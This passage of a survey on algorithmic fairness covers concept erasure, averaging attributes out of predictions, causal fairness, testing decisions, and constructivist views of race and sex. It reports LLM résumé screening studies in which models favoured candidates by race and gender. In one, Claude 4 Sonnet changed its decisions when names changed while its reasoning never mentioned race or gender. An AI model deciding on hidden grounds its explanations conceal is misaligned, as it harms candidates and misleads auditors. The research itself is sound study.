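For a linear reader, LEACE lowered task AUROC by 0.176 and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Conditional leakage was about the same under both, so LEACE made the tube no harder to detect than TC-LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis, despite the larger drop in AUROC.

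The results showed the forced offset. Before erasure, a linear reader told treated pneumothoraces from normal images (those with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube) more reliably than untreated ones, by 0.063. After LEACE, it was worse at recognising the treated ones, by 0.194, because equal averages required it to lower the scores of patients with tubes. Comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status accounted for 73% of LEACE's total loss. From the original embeddings, the theory had predicted a loss of 0.146 for these comparisons, and the measured loss was 0.128. A custodian could have estimated the loss before erasing anything.

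TC-LEACE also beat LEACE on comparisons in which neither patient had a tube, by 0.854 to 0.808, so its advantage did not come only from letting the reader use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Classifiers for pneumothorax are known to take this shortcut, which makes them less useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

The usual audits would have missed the remaining leakage. On the data used for fitting, a linear probe for the tube always scores exactly 0.5 after LEACE. On new patients, the attacker still did well among those with the same diagnosis, but its overall score was 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone provides. An auditor who saw only the overall scores could wrongly conclude that the embeddings add nothing. About 80% of the pairs behind the overall score involve patients with different diagnoses, and LEACE had made those pairs harder to rank. This kind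 of audit would also have rated TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, because it treats what the diagnosis reveals as a failure.

When Kim and colleagues subtracted from each embedding whatever the attribute predicts, the attribute became easier to recover. With RAD-DINO, an MLP attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The certificate example, where the number is 1 for holders and 0 for others, shows how this can happen. Subtracting each group's average, 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, leaves male holders with 0.4, female holders with 0.7, male non-holders with −0.6 and female non-holders with −0.3. Anyone who knows a person's certificate status can now tell their sex from the number, which was impossible before the subtraction.

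The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on what kind of model recipients train on the embeddings. An MLP lost only 0.021 of its task AUROC after LEACE, so an organisation whose recipients train nonlinear models would gain little by switching to TC-LEACE. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers. The experiment also covers only one pair of attributes, which are unusually strongly associated, and on face photographs the gain in accuracy appeared only for strongly associated pairs. Diagnostic labels were poor predictors of race in the study by Gichoya and colleagues, so the offset from erasing race would usually be much smaller than that from erasing a chest tube.

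Strong associations also cause a practical problem because they leave few people in some groups. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and each eraser was fitted on about a hundred of them. In that group, a linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the embeddings they were releasing, so that the guarantees held exactly, TC-LEACE reduced the linear attacker's score to roughly 0.5 in both diagnostic groups. An MLP attacker scored 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. This suggests that a larger sample would improve TC-LEACE's protection but not make it complete.

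### Averaging the attribute out of a prediction

Economists had already proposed something similar for models that predict from named variables. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to keep variables such as postcodes but stop them from acting as proxies for a protected attribute. Their method includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, then ignores each person's own attribute when making predictions. They demonstrated it on data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers.

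The insurance version of the method applies to any statistical model. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define the price for a customer with permitted features x as

h(x) = Σ μ(x, z) P(z), summed over every value z of the attribute.

Here μ(x, z) is the expected claim of a customer with features x and attribute z, and P(z) is the share of all customers with that attribute. A model that never receives the attribute effectively computes the same sum with P(z | x), the share among customers with features x, in place of P(z). It therefore implicitly uses the features to predict the attribute.

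Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented health insurance example in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women.

| Claims per policy | Women | Men | Ignoring sex | Averaging sex out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32/133 = 0.241 | 4/24 = 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28/131 = 0.214 | 48/301 = 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores sex would charge smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers, mainly because most smokers are women. Averaging reduces the difference to 0.016, which reflects smoking itself. It also lowers women's share of the total premium from 47.8% to 45.7%, although they account for 53.6% of the claims.

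Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied Pope and Sydnor's method to predicting whether defendants released before trial will fail to appear in court. In their hypothetical example, 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record. If the model omits race, a record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk. If it includes race, a record adds 54.1 points and being Black adds 33.0. The 16.6-point difference in the effect of a record is the effect of race multiplied by how strongly a record predicts race, about 0.5. Yang and Dobbie would keep the 54.1 points for a record and give everybody the same average value for race. Using data from New York City, they found that this would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

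Averaging gives two people with the same permitted features the same prediction and lets the groups' average predictions differ as far as their features do, which TC-LEACE also aims to do. In the certificate example, it would give every holder 10 extra points, with no offset for men. But averaging changes only one model's predictions. Anyone who received the underlying features could still use them to predict sex, so averaging does not provide the privacy that He and colleagues designed their eraser to protect.

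The method also has drawbacks. An insurer must collect the protected attribute, which customers may not want to give. The averaged prices can also bring in the wrong total. In the example, they cover 110.77 claims when the customers made 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8%. More fundamentally, the formula needs an expected claim for every combination of features and attribute. If one of the features is a degree from a girls' college, no data can show what a man with that degree would claim, so the insurer has to drop the feature or assume a figure.

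The resulting prices may also fail tests of equality between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the permitted features fully determine a customer's risk, so the protected attribute adds nothing and the ordinary price needs no correction. That price still fails all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups, which the paper calls puzzling. The failure is less puzzling for a criterion that demands equal average prices, because groups with different risks can have equal average prices only if some people with equal risks pay different prices.

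### Deciding which features are legitimate

All these methods require someone to decide what may legitimately differ between the groups. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, express that decision in causal terms. An analyst draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, for example from sex to schooling, from schooling to the certificate, and from the certificate to the hiring score. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences but that the analyst accepts as a fair basis for decisions. If the certificate is resolving, the path through it is acceptable. A path from sex to the score that avoids every resolving variable is unresolved discrimination. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), a survey of the field, gives playing the game Candy Crush as an example of a variable that is not resolving, because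 it is useful to the model only as an indication of sex.

The causal version can disagree with TC-LEACE. Suppose women face more obstacles to getting the certificate, so the women who hold it are more able on average than the men who do. The representation will then reveal sex among holders partly because it records ability, and TC-LEACE will delete some of that information. A causal analyst might regard ability as another resolving variable and keep it. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that no criterion based only on observed data can determine whether the attribute influences a prediction by a route that avoids the resolving variables. A conditional AUROC therefore can't answer that question, whether it is 0.5 or higher. The causal approach avoids this limit only by assuming a causal graph, which people may also dispute.

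The main objection to this view is that the list of legitimate features settles much of the moral question, and the list cannot be derived mathematically. Lindholm and colleagues take the division between permitted and protected features as given by a legislator. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, designed a method that finds proxies inside a model and refers each one to a "normative judgment oracle", a human expert who decides whether its use is acceptable. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes an impasse in the research literature over which differences count as explained and which as discrimination.

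A mistake in the list of legitimate features can be serious. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which Datta and colleagues discuss, a company required a high-school diploma for better jobs. The requirement disadvantaged Black employees and had little to do with competence in those jobs. An engineer who had listed the diploma as a legitimate feature would have preserved its association with race.

A feature can be relevant to a decision and still carry past discrimination. Criminal records, for example, reflect policing as well as conduct. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the prediction still uses the resulting records after race is averaged out. In Yang and Dobbie's example, when the model omits race, the average predicted risk is 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.32 for white defendants. After averaging, the figures are 0.64 and 0.37, so most of the gap remains. Lindholm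 and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment does not try to correct historical or current injustice.

Yang and Dobbie's partial remedy is to fit the model on white defendants only and apply it to everybody. They reason that biased policing is less likely to have distorted the link between past records and future risk among white people. In their example, the average predicted risk falls to 0.53 for Black defendants and 0.20 for white defendants, but the gap is wider than after averaging because a record now adds 66.6 points. The remedy can correct the weight on a record but not the record itself, so a Black defendant whose record is the result of biased policing still receives all 66.6 points.

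Defenders reply that erasing across the whole population also involves a judgement about legitimate features, namely that no difference between the groups is legitimate. It therefore imposes the 3-point offset whether the certificate is essential to the job or a pretext. They think it is better to make the judgement openly and for a particular task. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* presents these deliberate decisions about individual variables as central to the causal approach. If a court or regulator finds that a diploma has no bearing on the job, an engineer can remove it from the list of legitimate features and erase whatever it reveals about race.

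This is a good reply where people can agree on whether a feature is legitimate. Yang and Dobbie doubt that they often can. Pope and Sydnor had sorted variables into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but Yang and Dobbie instead remove the proxy effect from every variable that correlates with race. This is also a judgement, since it accepts whatever predicts the outcome among people of the same race. The reply is weaker for a feature such as an arrest record, which is partly a fair indication of conduct and partly a result of unfair treatment. An engineer can list it as legitimate or leave it off the list, but either choice will be partly wrong unless somebody can separate the two parts.

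A realistic list of legitimate features would also be longer than the one-item list in the certificate example. If the certificate is the only legitimate feature, TC-LEACE treats years of experience as leakage to the extent that male and female certificate holders differ in experience. But adding experience and other qualifications to the list divides applicants into ever smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so an employer with a thousand applicants would average fewer than one person per combination. An eraser that deleted a direction for each combination could erase all of a 768-number representation.

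## The view that the attribute should stay and the decisions be tested

Some lawyers and economists think it is a mistake to change the information a model receives, as both kinds of eraser do. They argue that discrimination harms people through decisions, and that nobody can predict those decisions by inspecting the inputs. They would leave the representation unchanged, train the most accurate model they can, and then compare how it treats different groups.

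### The input fallacy

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) makes this case for US consumer credit, where lenders set interest rates partly according to a predicted risk of default. Courts and regulators have traditionally judged such prices by examining their inputs. The fallacy is the belief that keeping certain inputs out of a machine-learning model makes its prices non-discriminatory. Goldman Sachs relied on this belief when it responded to a complaint that a man had received a credit limit twenty times his wife's. The bank said that its algorithms do not have access to a customer's gender.

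Gillis built a hypothetical lender to see what happens when inputs are removed, using records of Boston mortgage applications in 1990 with about 40 variables per applicant. The records show who got a loan but not who repaid it, so Gillis simulated defaults with a model of loan approvals adjusted to match published default rates. A machine-learning algorithm trained on 2,000 borrowers then predicted the risk of default for another 2,000.

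Removing a protected attribute achieved little. A model could use the other variables to predict whether an applicant was older than the area's median age (AUROC 0.84) and whether the applicant was married (AUROC 0.9). US law restricts lenders' use of both traits. Neither result depends on the simulated defaults, and the data contained none of the shopping or browsing records that some online lenders now use.

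When Gillis dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred only because the model had less information to distinguish between any two borrowers. Gillis also claims that ordinary mortgage variables predict whether a borrower is Black better than postcodes do. The AUROCs printed in the article contradict this, at 0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for postcodes, so the comparison is weak evidence unless the two figures were swapped.

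A stricter policy would allow only approved inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for choosing them. The test splits each variable into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder, and rejects the variable if the remainder correlates with a protected attribute. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass.

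Gillis also worries that a short list of approved inputs would keep people from getting credit. About 11% of US adults have no credit record, and another 8.3% have one too thin or too old to score. Conventional scores count mortgage payments but often leave out rent, which understates the reliability of renters, many of whom belong to racial minorities. A lender could correct this by adding rental payments to its data. Those payments may correlate with race, so a rule against proxies could prohibit the information that would reduce the gap.

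### Why a model may need the attribute

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding a model to race may do harm. Their main result is that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses a prediction, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. However many applicants a college admits from each group, it does best by choosing the most promising people in that group, and the most accurate model identifies them best. In an empirical example about college admissions, they showed that including race in the model can increase both equity and efficiency.

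Race can improve a prediction when the same fact means different things in different groups. Suppose fewer of a college's minority applicants could afford test coaching. A low score would then be a weaker sign of poor performance in college for them than for other applicants.

| | Majority applicants | Share who would graduate | Minority applicants | Share who would graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
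| High score | 400 | 80% | 50 | 80% |
| Low score | 400 | 50% | 100 | 70% |

A model that uses only the scores predicts the same 54% for every low scorer. The college admits all 450 high scorers and fills the last 50 places by lot, which on average go to 40 majority and 10 minority applicants. It can expect 387 graduates and 60 minority students. With a model that also uses race, the college gives the last 50 places to minority applicants, which raises the expected number of graduates to 395 and of minority students to 100. If an eraser removed race completely, the college could do no better than it does with the scores alone.

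Gillis simulates a credit example with the same structure. Ability is equally common in both groups, but discrimination in college admissions makes college attendance a poorer measure of ability for minority borrowers. A regression that uses only college attendance predicts more defaults among minority borrowers, and adding race brings the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

Including race can also have the opposite effect. If only 30% of the low-scoring minority applicants would graduate, the model that uses race would rank them last, and the college would admit 50 minority students instead of 60. Kleinberg and colleagues would let a college that wanted more minority students lower their threshold, but that would mean choosing between applicants by race, and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Gillis concludes that nobody can know in advance whether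 including a protected attribute will widen or narrow a gap, so someone has to measure the effect.

### How a regulator could test decisions

Under Gillis's proposal, a lender would give the regulator its pricing rule. The regulator would apply the rule to a data set of hypothetical borrowers whose race, sex and other traits it knows, and compare the resulting prices. Because an automated rule exists before any customer receives a price, the regulator could run this test before the lender makes any loans.

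A difference in average prices would not settle whether the rule discriminates, so Gillis suggests two further comparisons. The regulator could check whether the rule gives the same price to borrowers who are "similarly situated", a legal term for people the law expects a lender to treat alike. It could also check whether the rule widens or narrows the gap between groups compared with existing lending methods.

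The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already used a comparison with existing methods. The online lender Upstart compared its machine-learning model with a hypothetical traditional one, and the bureau reported in 2019 that the new model approved 27% more applicants and charged those approved 16% lower rates on average. Credit was therefore easier to get overall, but the gap between groups could still have widened.

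Deciding which borrowers are similarly situated requires a list of characteristics that may justify different prices, and choosing that list is also a problem for TC-LEACE. Gillis accepts that the list is a moral choice and that it may include characteristics, such as credit scores, that are a source of disadvantage. But a regulator uses the list only to judge the prices, so the lender may still use other information if prices for similar borrowers don't differ too much. If a court later removes diplomas from the list, the regulator can rerun the test on the same prices, whereas an engineer would have to fit a new eraser and retrain every model that used the old one.

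Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, propose comparing a lender's profits on loans to different groups. If loans to women earn more than loans to men, the lender has probably been charging women too much for their actual risk. They applied the measure to about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online platform. This kind of test relies on what borrowers repaid, so it can only find a problem after the lender has set the prices.

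### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Gillis says little about erasure. In a footnote, Gillis rejects methods that modify a model's input data, including a proposal by Cofone, because they often lack a clear criterion and often alter only the training data. Neither objection applies to LEACE, which has an exact criterion and transforms every new applicant's representation. A better objection is that LEACE's criterion concerns averages, while most decisions depend on who is above a cut-off.

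Suppose a representation consists of one number, a suitability score. Half the men score 40, half score 60, and every woman scores 50. Both groups average 50, so the score is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. A linear probe for sex has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Yet the employer's choice of cut-off determines which group does better:

| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
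| 45 | 50% | 100% |
| 55 | 50% | 0% |

More realistic scores can produce the same problem. If men's and women's scores are both normally distributed around 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 5 for women, a cut-off of 65 selects 6.7% of the men and 0.13% of the women. The problem is greatest for selective employers, because a difference in spread matters most at the extremes.

Full independence would prevent gaps in selection. If nothing about sex can be learned from the representation, every score computed from it has the same distribution among men and women, so every cut-off selects the same share of each, even when the groups differ in a legitimate qualification. In the certificate example, an employer who wanted 450 people would have to select about 225 women, although only 150 women hold the certificate. Supporters of testing can therefore object to linear guardedness because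 it permits large gaps in selection, and to full independence because it rules out even gaps that a lawful requirement would justify.

### What erasure has done to actual decisions

The older evidence comes from the web biographies, where a classifier assigns each person a profession. If it recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, a recruiter using it to search for surgeons would miss more of the women. As described earlier, INLP and LEACE each roughly halved the combined gap, but most of LEACE's reduction disappeared when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier. Erasure therefore changed decisions, but the size of the change does not follow from the guarantee.

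Employers can now give a résumé to a large language model and ask whether to interview the candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied this use with 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

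These instructions worked with short, simple prompts, and the four open models the researchers tested had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The gaps grew when the prompt also described the employer, using text from the careers page of a company such as Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They persisted in the commercial models after the researchers deleted all phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

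The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This supports testing decisions, since an auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models from the inside. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every word or part of a word. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they found the direction in each layer that separates the average vectors for the two races, and another for the two genders, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. For a direction u of length 1, they replaced each vector v with

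v − (v·u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. This gives every candidate the same neutral value in that direction. INLP sets the value to zero instead. In preliminary tests, a similar zeroing method so damaged the Gemma-3 models that they could not give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5 points. Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt, on smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked across several employers and prompts, although they found the directions using unrelated examples.

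Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown little bias, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

These are good results for erasure by the standard its critics prefer. But each comparison used two versions of the same résumé, so the candidates' race was unrelated to their qualifications. The experiment did not test what the edit does when the two are entangled. It might, for example, also weaken the signal of a qualification that one group holds more often. MMLU measures general knowledge, so it cannot show this either. Researchers would need to know which candidates were good at the job. Karvonen and Marks also did not aim to remove every trace of race and gender from the models, so another method might still recover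 both.

Organisations can also remove the signals from the résumé before a model reads it. In the scrubbing studies described earlier, models could often still predict gender after the signals were removed. Those results measure how much information about gender remains in the representations, and the effect on decisions could be larger or smaller.

Karvonen and Marks measured decisions on anonymised résumés, adding one line that said the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another with a highly selective employer, the gaps reached 7.6 points, and the internal edit reduced most of them to below 2.5. College names also suggest prestige and location, but an edit built from racial directions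 would probably not have reduced the gaps so much if the models had been responding only to those.

This result also shows that a test's design can hide a problem. If an auditor swaps only names and pronouns, and the employer's software deletes them, both versions of the résumé become identical and the measured gap is zero. Real men and women could still get different scores because of their colleges, hobbies or career gaps. To find that difference, the auditor would have to compare real applicants and again decide which of them count as similar.

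### The reply from supporters of erasure

Testing decisions requires information about protected attributes. An employer that sets different thresholds for men and women needs to know each applicant's sex when it decides. If it uses one threshold, an auditor still needs to know the sex of enough applicants afterwards to test the decisions. LEACE requires this information only for the people whose data is used to fit it.

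This advantage is smaller than it seems, because an organisation also needs protected data to check that an eraser works on new people. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. An employer that erased sex and kept no record of it could not discover a gap like the one in the 40, 50 and 60 example.

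Testing decisions also requires enough data. Suppose an employer selects about 10% of 500 men and 500 women. The difference between the two selection rates has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a real gap of two or three points. Gillis's regulator could avoid this by testing many lenders on one large data set of hypothetical borrowers, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that those borrowers resemble each lender's real customers.

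The other reply concerns representations that an organisation shares. A test of decisions covers one rule applied to one population. If a software company sells the same résumé embeddings to a hundred employers, one may use a cut-off of 45 and another a cut-off of 55, and a test at the first would not measure the harm to women at the second. Recipients can also use embeddings to infer an applicant's sex or a patient's treatment without making a decision an auditor could examine.

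Testing therefore suits a lender that keeps its data and sets its own prices. It is much less useful to a hospital that publishes X-ray embeddings, because the hospital can't test decisions that other people have yet to make. The hospital can use a contract to limit what recipients do with the embeddings, or it can change the embeddings before release.

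## The view that there is no separate attribute to remove

Full erasure, conditional erasure and tests of decisions all start with a column of labels for sex or race and treat everything else in the record as separate from it. Some philosophers and legal scholars object that schooling, occupation and neighbourhood are part of what it is to be a woman, or to be Black, in a given society. If they are right, no method can remove sex or race and keep everything else about the person.

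### Sex as a box in a diagram

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, aim this argument at causal fairness methods, which draw the division explicitly. Their main example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, mainly because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. Within departments, women did about as well as men. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as three boxes, with arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. Pearl treats this last arrow, the direct effect, as intentional discrimination. To measure it for mathematics, an analyst imagines that everybody applies to mathematics, then compares the admission rate if all reported being male with the rate if all reported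 being female.

The diagram can be written as two equations, D = f(S) and A = g(S, D), where S is sex, D is department and A is admission. The analyst must assume that fixing D leaves g unchanged. Causal modellers call this assumption modularity, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it commits modellers to a false picture of society, in which sex exists apart from who studies what and would keep its present meaning if men and women chose the same departments.

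### Causes and constituents

The objection depends on the difference between causing something and being what it consists of. A rock that breaks a window is separate from the window and hits it before it breaks. A university's departments and students don't cause the university in this way, because there is no university until they exist.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as an example of a social category. Someone could draw causal arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in papal infallibility, then ask what effect being Catholic has when both are held constant. Modularity would imply that if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have the same other effects. The Pope remains a Catholic figure even if one Catholic skips Mass and rejects him, so changing one person's beliefs doesn't separate the papacy from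 the religion.

They claim that sex works similarly. Mathematics is "a male-y thing" because more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. Facts like these partly make up the social status of being a man or a woman, so asking how women would fare if as many women as men applied means asking about a society in which sex means something else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this view with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, since nothing else in anyone's life depends on earlobes. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be much more serious. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because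 of the facts that causal diagrams show as effects of sex.

The example shows that the wrong depends on those facts, but not that they are parts of sex. A critic could say that sex is a bodily trait, and that rejecting people for it is worse because of how society treats those who have it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to tell a constituent from a correlate. Nobody would count visits to Pinterest as part of being a woman, but schooling and occupation are harder to classify. Constructionists disagree about this. According to *Constructing race* (Mallon, 2018), some think that concepts and practices make up race, while others also include the consequences of those practices.

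*What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (Hu, 2022) applies the idea to models that use features correlated with race. On Hu's "thick constructivist" account, to have a race is to occupy a social position that society assigns on the basis of physical traits. Certain statistical regularities define that position, so acting on them is acting on race. If residential segregation is one of these regularities, a lender that uses neighbourhood is using part of race itself rather than a stand-in for it.

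The account awkwardly implies that, if holding fewer certificates is part of women's social position, an employer that requires a certificate is acting on sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not call the rule wrongful for that reason alone, since they think deciding which such actions are wrong requires a separate moral theory. But they do think the usual grounds for separating disparate treatment from disparate impact fail.

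*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes a similar objection to averaging race out of a prediction. The method assumes that race and its proxies are distinct and that a regression can separate their effects. The race column usually comes from people's own answers or an official's judgement, and both depend on shared beliefs about who belongs to which race. Those beliefs have relied on the supposed proxies. In the nineteenth century, US courts settled disputed cases by looking at hair texture or nose shape. Census officials had instructions to count people of mixed White and American Indian descent as White if they lived among Whites, and as Indian if they lived among Indians.

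In those cases, residence helped determine the label, so removing race from residence makes little sense. However, those cases involved people whose race was in doubt. Most people today report their race on a form without anybody checking their address, and a regression can measure how far their answers correlate with where they live. The history supports the claim that racial labels are conventions better than the claim that today's labels cannot be statistically separated from postcodes. The article says its objection is conceptual and not about empirical rigour.

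### A women's college on a résumé

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) uses attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, as an example of a trait that might either be a proxy for sex or partly constitute it. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 50 of the women went to a women's college. Each applicant's representation has two numbers. The first, which might come from names and pronouns, is 1 for women and 0 for men. The second is 1 for applicants who went to a women's college and 0 for everyone else. The employer fits LEACE using applicants' reported sex.

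| Applicants | Number | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.05) |
| Women from other colleges | 450 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.05) |
| Women from women's colleges | 50 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.95) |

LEACE removes the direct signal completely. Men and women now both average (0.5, 0.05), so the representation is linearly guarded. But the 50 graduates are still separated from everyone else. An employer that rejected anyone whose second number was above 0.5 would reject 50 women and no men. The other women also differ slightly from the men, which a nonlinear classifier could exploit.

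Supporters of full independence would say that the employer chose too weak a criterion. Full independence would prevent the harm, since no rule could then single out these graduates, but it would also hide which applicants had this education.

A constructivist would ask what the graduate's record would look like without her sex. She might have gone to a mixed college of the same standing or to a college that admitted only men, and these would be different lives. LEACE changes her second number from 1 to 0.95, which corresponds to neither. The size of the change depends on how many other women in the data went to women's colleges. Insurers who average sex out of their prices have the same difficulty with degrees from girls' colleges. Insurers see this as a gap in the data, but a constructivist would say that more data could not fill it, because a women's college is defined by whom it admits.

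### The reply from users of labels

Users of erasers can answer that they aren't trying to construct the same person without a sex. LEACE needs a label for each person in the fitting data and a statistical criterion, and anyone with labelled data can check whether the criterion holds. LEACE uses no causal diagram, so the objection to modularity doesn't apply to its theorem. The objection applies more directly to the causal methods that trace paths from the attribute through resolving variables.

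Courts also use recorded categories without settling what race is. In *Williams v. Dart*, a case discussed in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a sheriff near Chicago refused to release more than eighty people whom judges had granted bail. Four in five were Black, and a federal appeals court let the claim of intentional discrimination proceed. The article accepts that institutions may record race by asking people or by assigning it, and says that any method of identifying race simplifies it to some extent.

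Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend causal methods in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They agree that nobody can change a person's race without changing some of the features that make it up, but they deny that this stops race from being a cause. They compare race to the colour red. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, an experimenter can stop it pecking at a crimson object only by changing the specific shade, for example to cyan, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. Race could likewise be a high-level description of many lower-level features.

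On this account, a researcher who swaps the names on résumés can be changing race. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding ones, and Mossé and colleagues can say that race caused the difference. Some constructionists reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that, on many constructionist views, it is coherent to ask what would have happened had a person's race been different.

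But the causal model works only if the researcher states which lower-level features count as race. Mossé and colleagues call this mapping an alignment, and they acknowledge that choosing one takes moral judgement. The choice affects how to interpret erasure results. Karvonen and Marks's edit, for example, also reduced most of the gaps between candidates from historically Black and mostly white colleges. The edit did what it should if attending a historically Black college is part of race, but it may have removed legitimate information if the college is a separate qualification.

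People who test decisions for discrimination face the same choice. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) consider studies that try to isolate the effect of a defendant's race on prosecutors by holding criminal record and social class constant. Experiments have found that a Black-sounding name alone prompts beliefs about both, so a researcher who holds them constant may be removing part of what the prosecutor perceives as race. That can be justified if defendants with the same record deserve the same treatment, but that justification is moral, not statistical. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers should state and defend these assumptions, not that such tests are impossible.

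### What success against a label leaves open

An eraser supports the claim that a certain kind of classifier cannot predict a certain set of labels, and the reply works for that claim. It doesn't support the broader claim that the representation no longer contains sex or race. In the women's college example, LEACE stops linear classifiers from predicting self-reported sex, yet the employer can still reject people for a trait that only women have.

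Changing the source of the labels can change what LEACE removes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite a study by Freeman and colleagues in which people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothing, and as Black if the clothing was low-status. Suppose a data set has photographs of 500 people who describe themselves as Black and 500 who describe themselves as white. Half of each group wear high-status clothes, and one number in the representation is 1 for high-status clothes and 0 for low-status clothes. That number averages 0.5 in both groups, so LEACE fitted to the self-reports leaves it unchanged.

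Suppose an observer labels the same photographs but finds the race of 100 people hard to judge, 25 for each combination of self-reported race and clothing. The observer labels those 100 by their clothes, as white if the clothes are high-status and Black otherwise. There are again two groups of 500, but 55% of the people labelled white wear high-status clothes, compared with 45% of those labelled Black. An eraser fitted to the observer's labels would have to change the clothing number. After erasure based on self-reports, that number alone still predicts perceived race with an AUROC of 0.55.

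The better label depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to keep recipients from learning how people identify themselves would use self-reports. For discrimination, what a decision-maker perceives may matter more. In *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, Singh and Wodak (2024) point out that people sometimes suffer racial discrimination because somebody mistakes their race. Their actual race cannot explain this treatment, and Singh and Wodak argue that cases without a mistake should be explained the same way. This challenges the constructivists too, since it suggests that discrimination doesn't show that race exists. It also gives an engineer a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

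What LEACE removes also depends on the list of categories. If the label "Asian" combines two equally large groups whose average scores are 40 and 60, and white applicants average 50, the score is linearly guarded and LEACE does not change it. With separate labels for the two groups, LEACE would have to remove the difference. Officials have often disagreed about such categories. In 1920 an Oregon court found Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military, eligible for citizenship under a law that admitted "free white persons". The Supreme Court later ruled that he was not white, on the ground that this was common knowledge.

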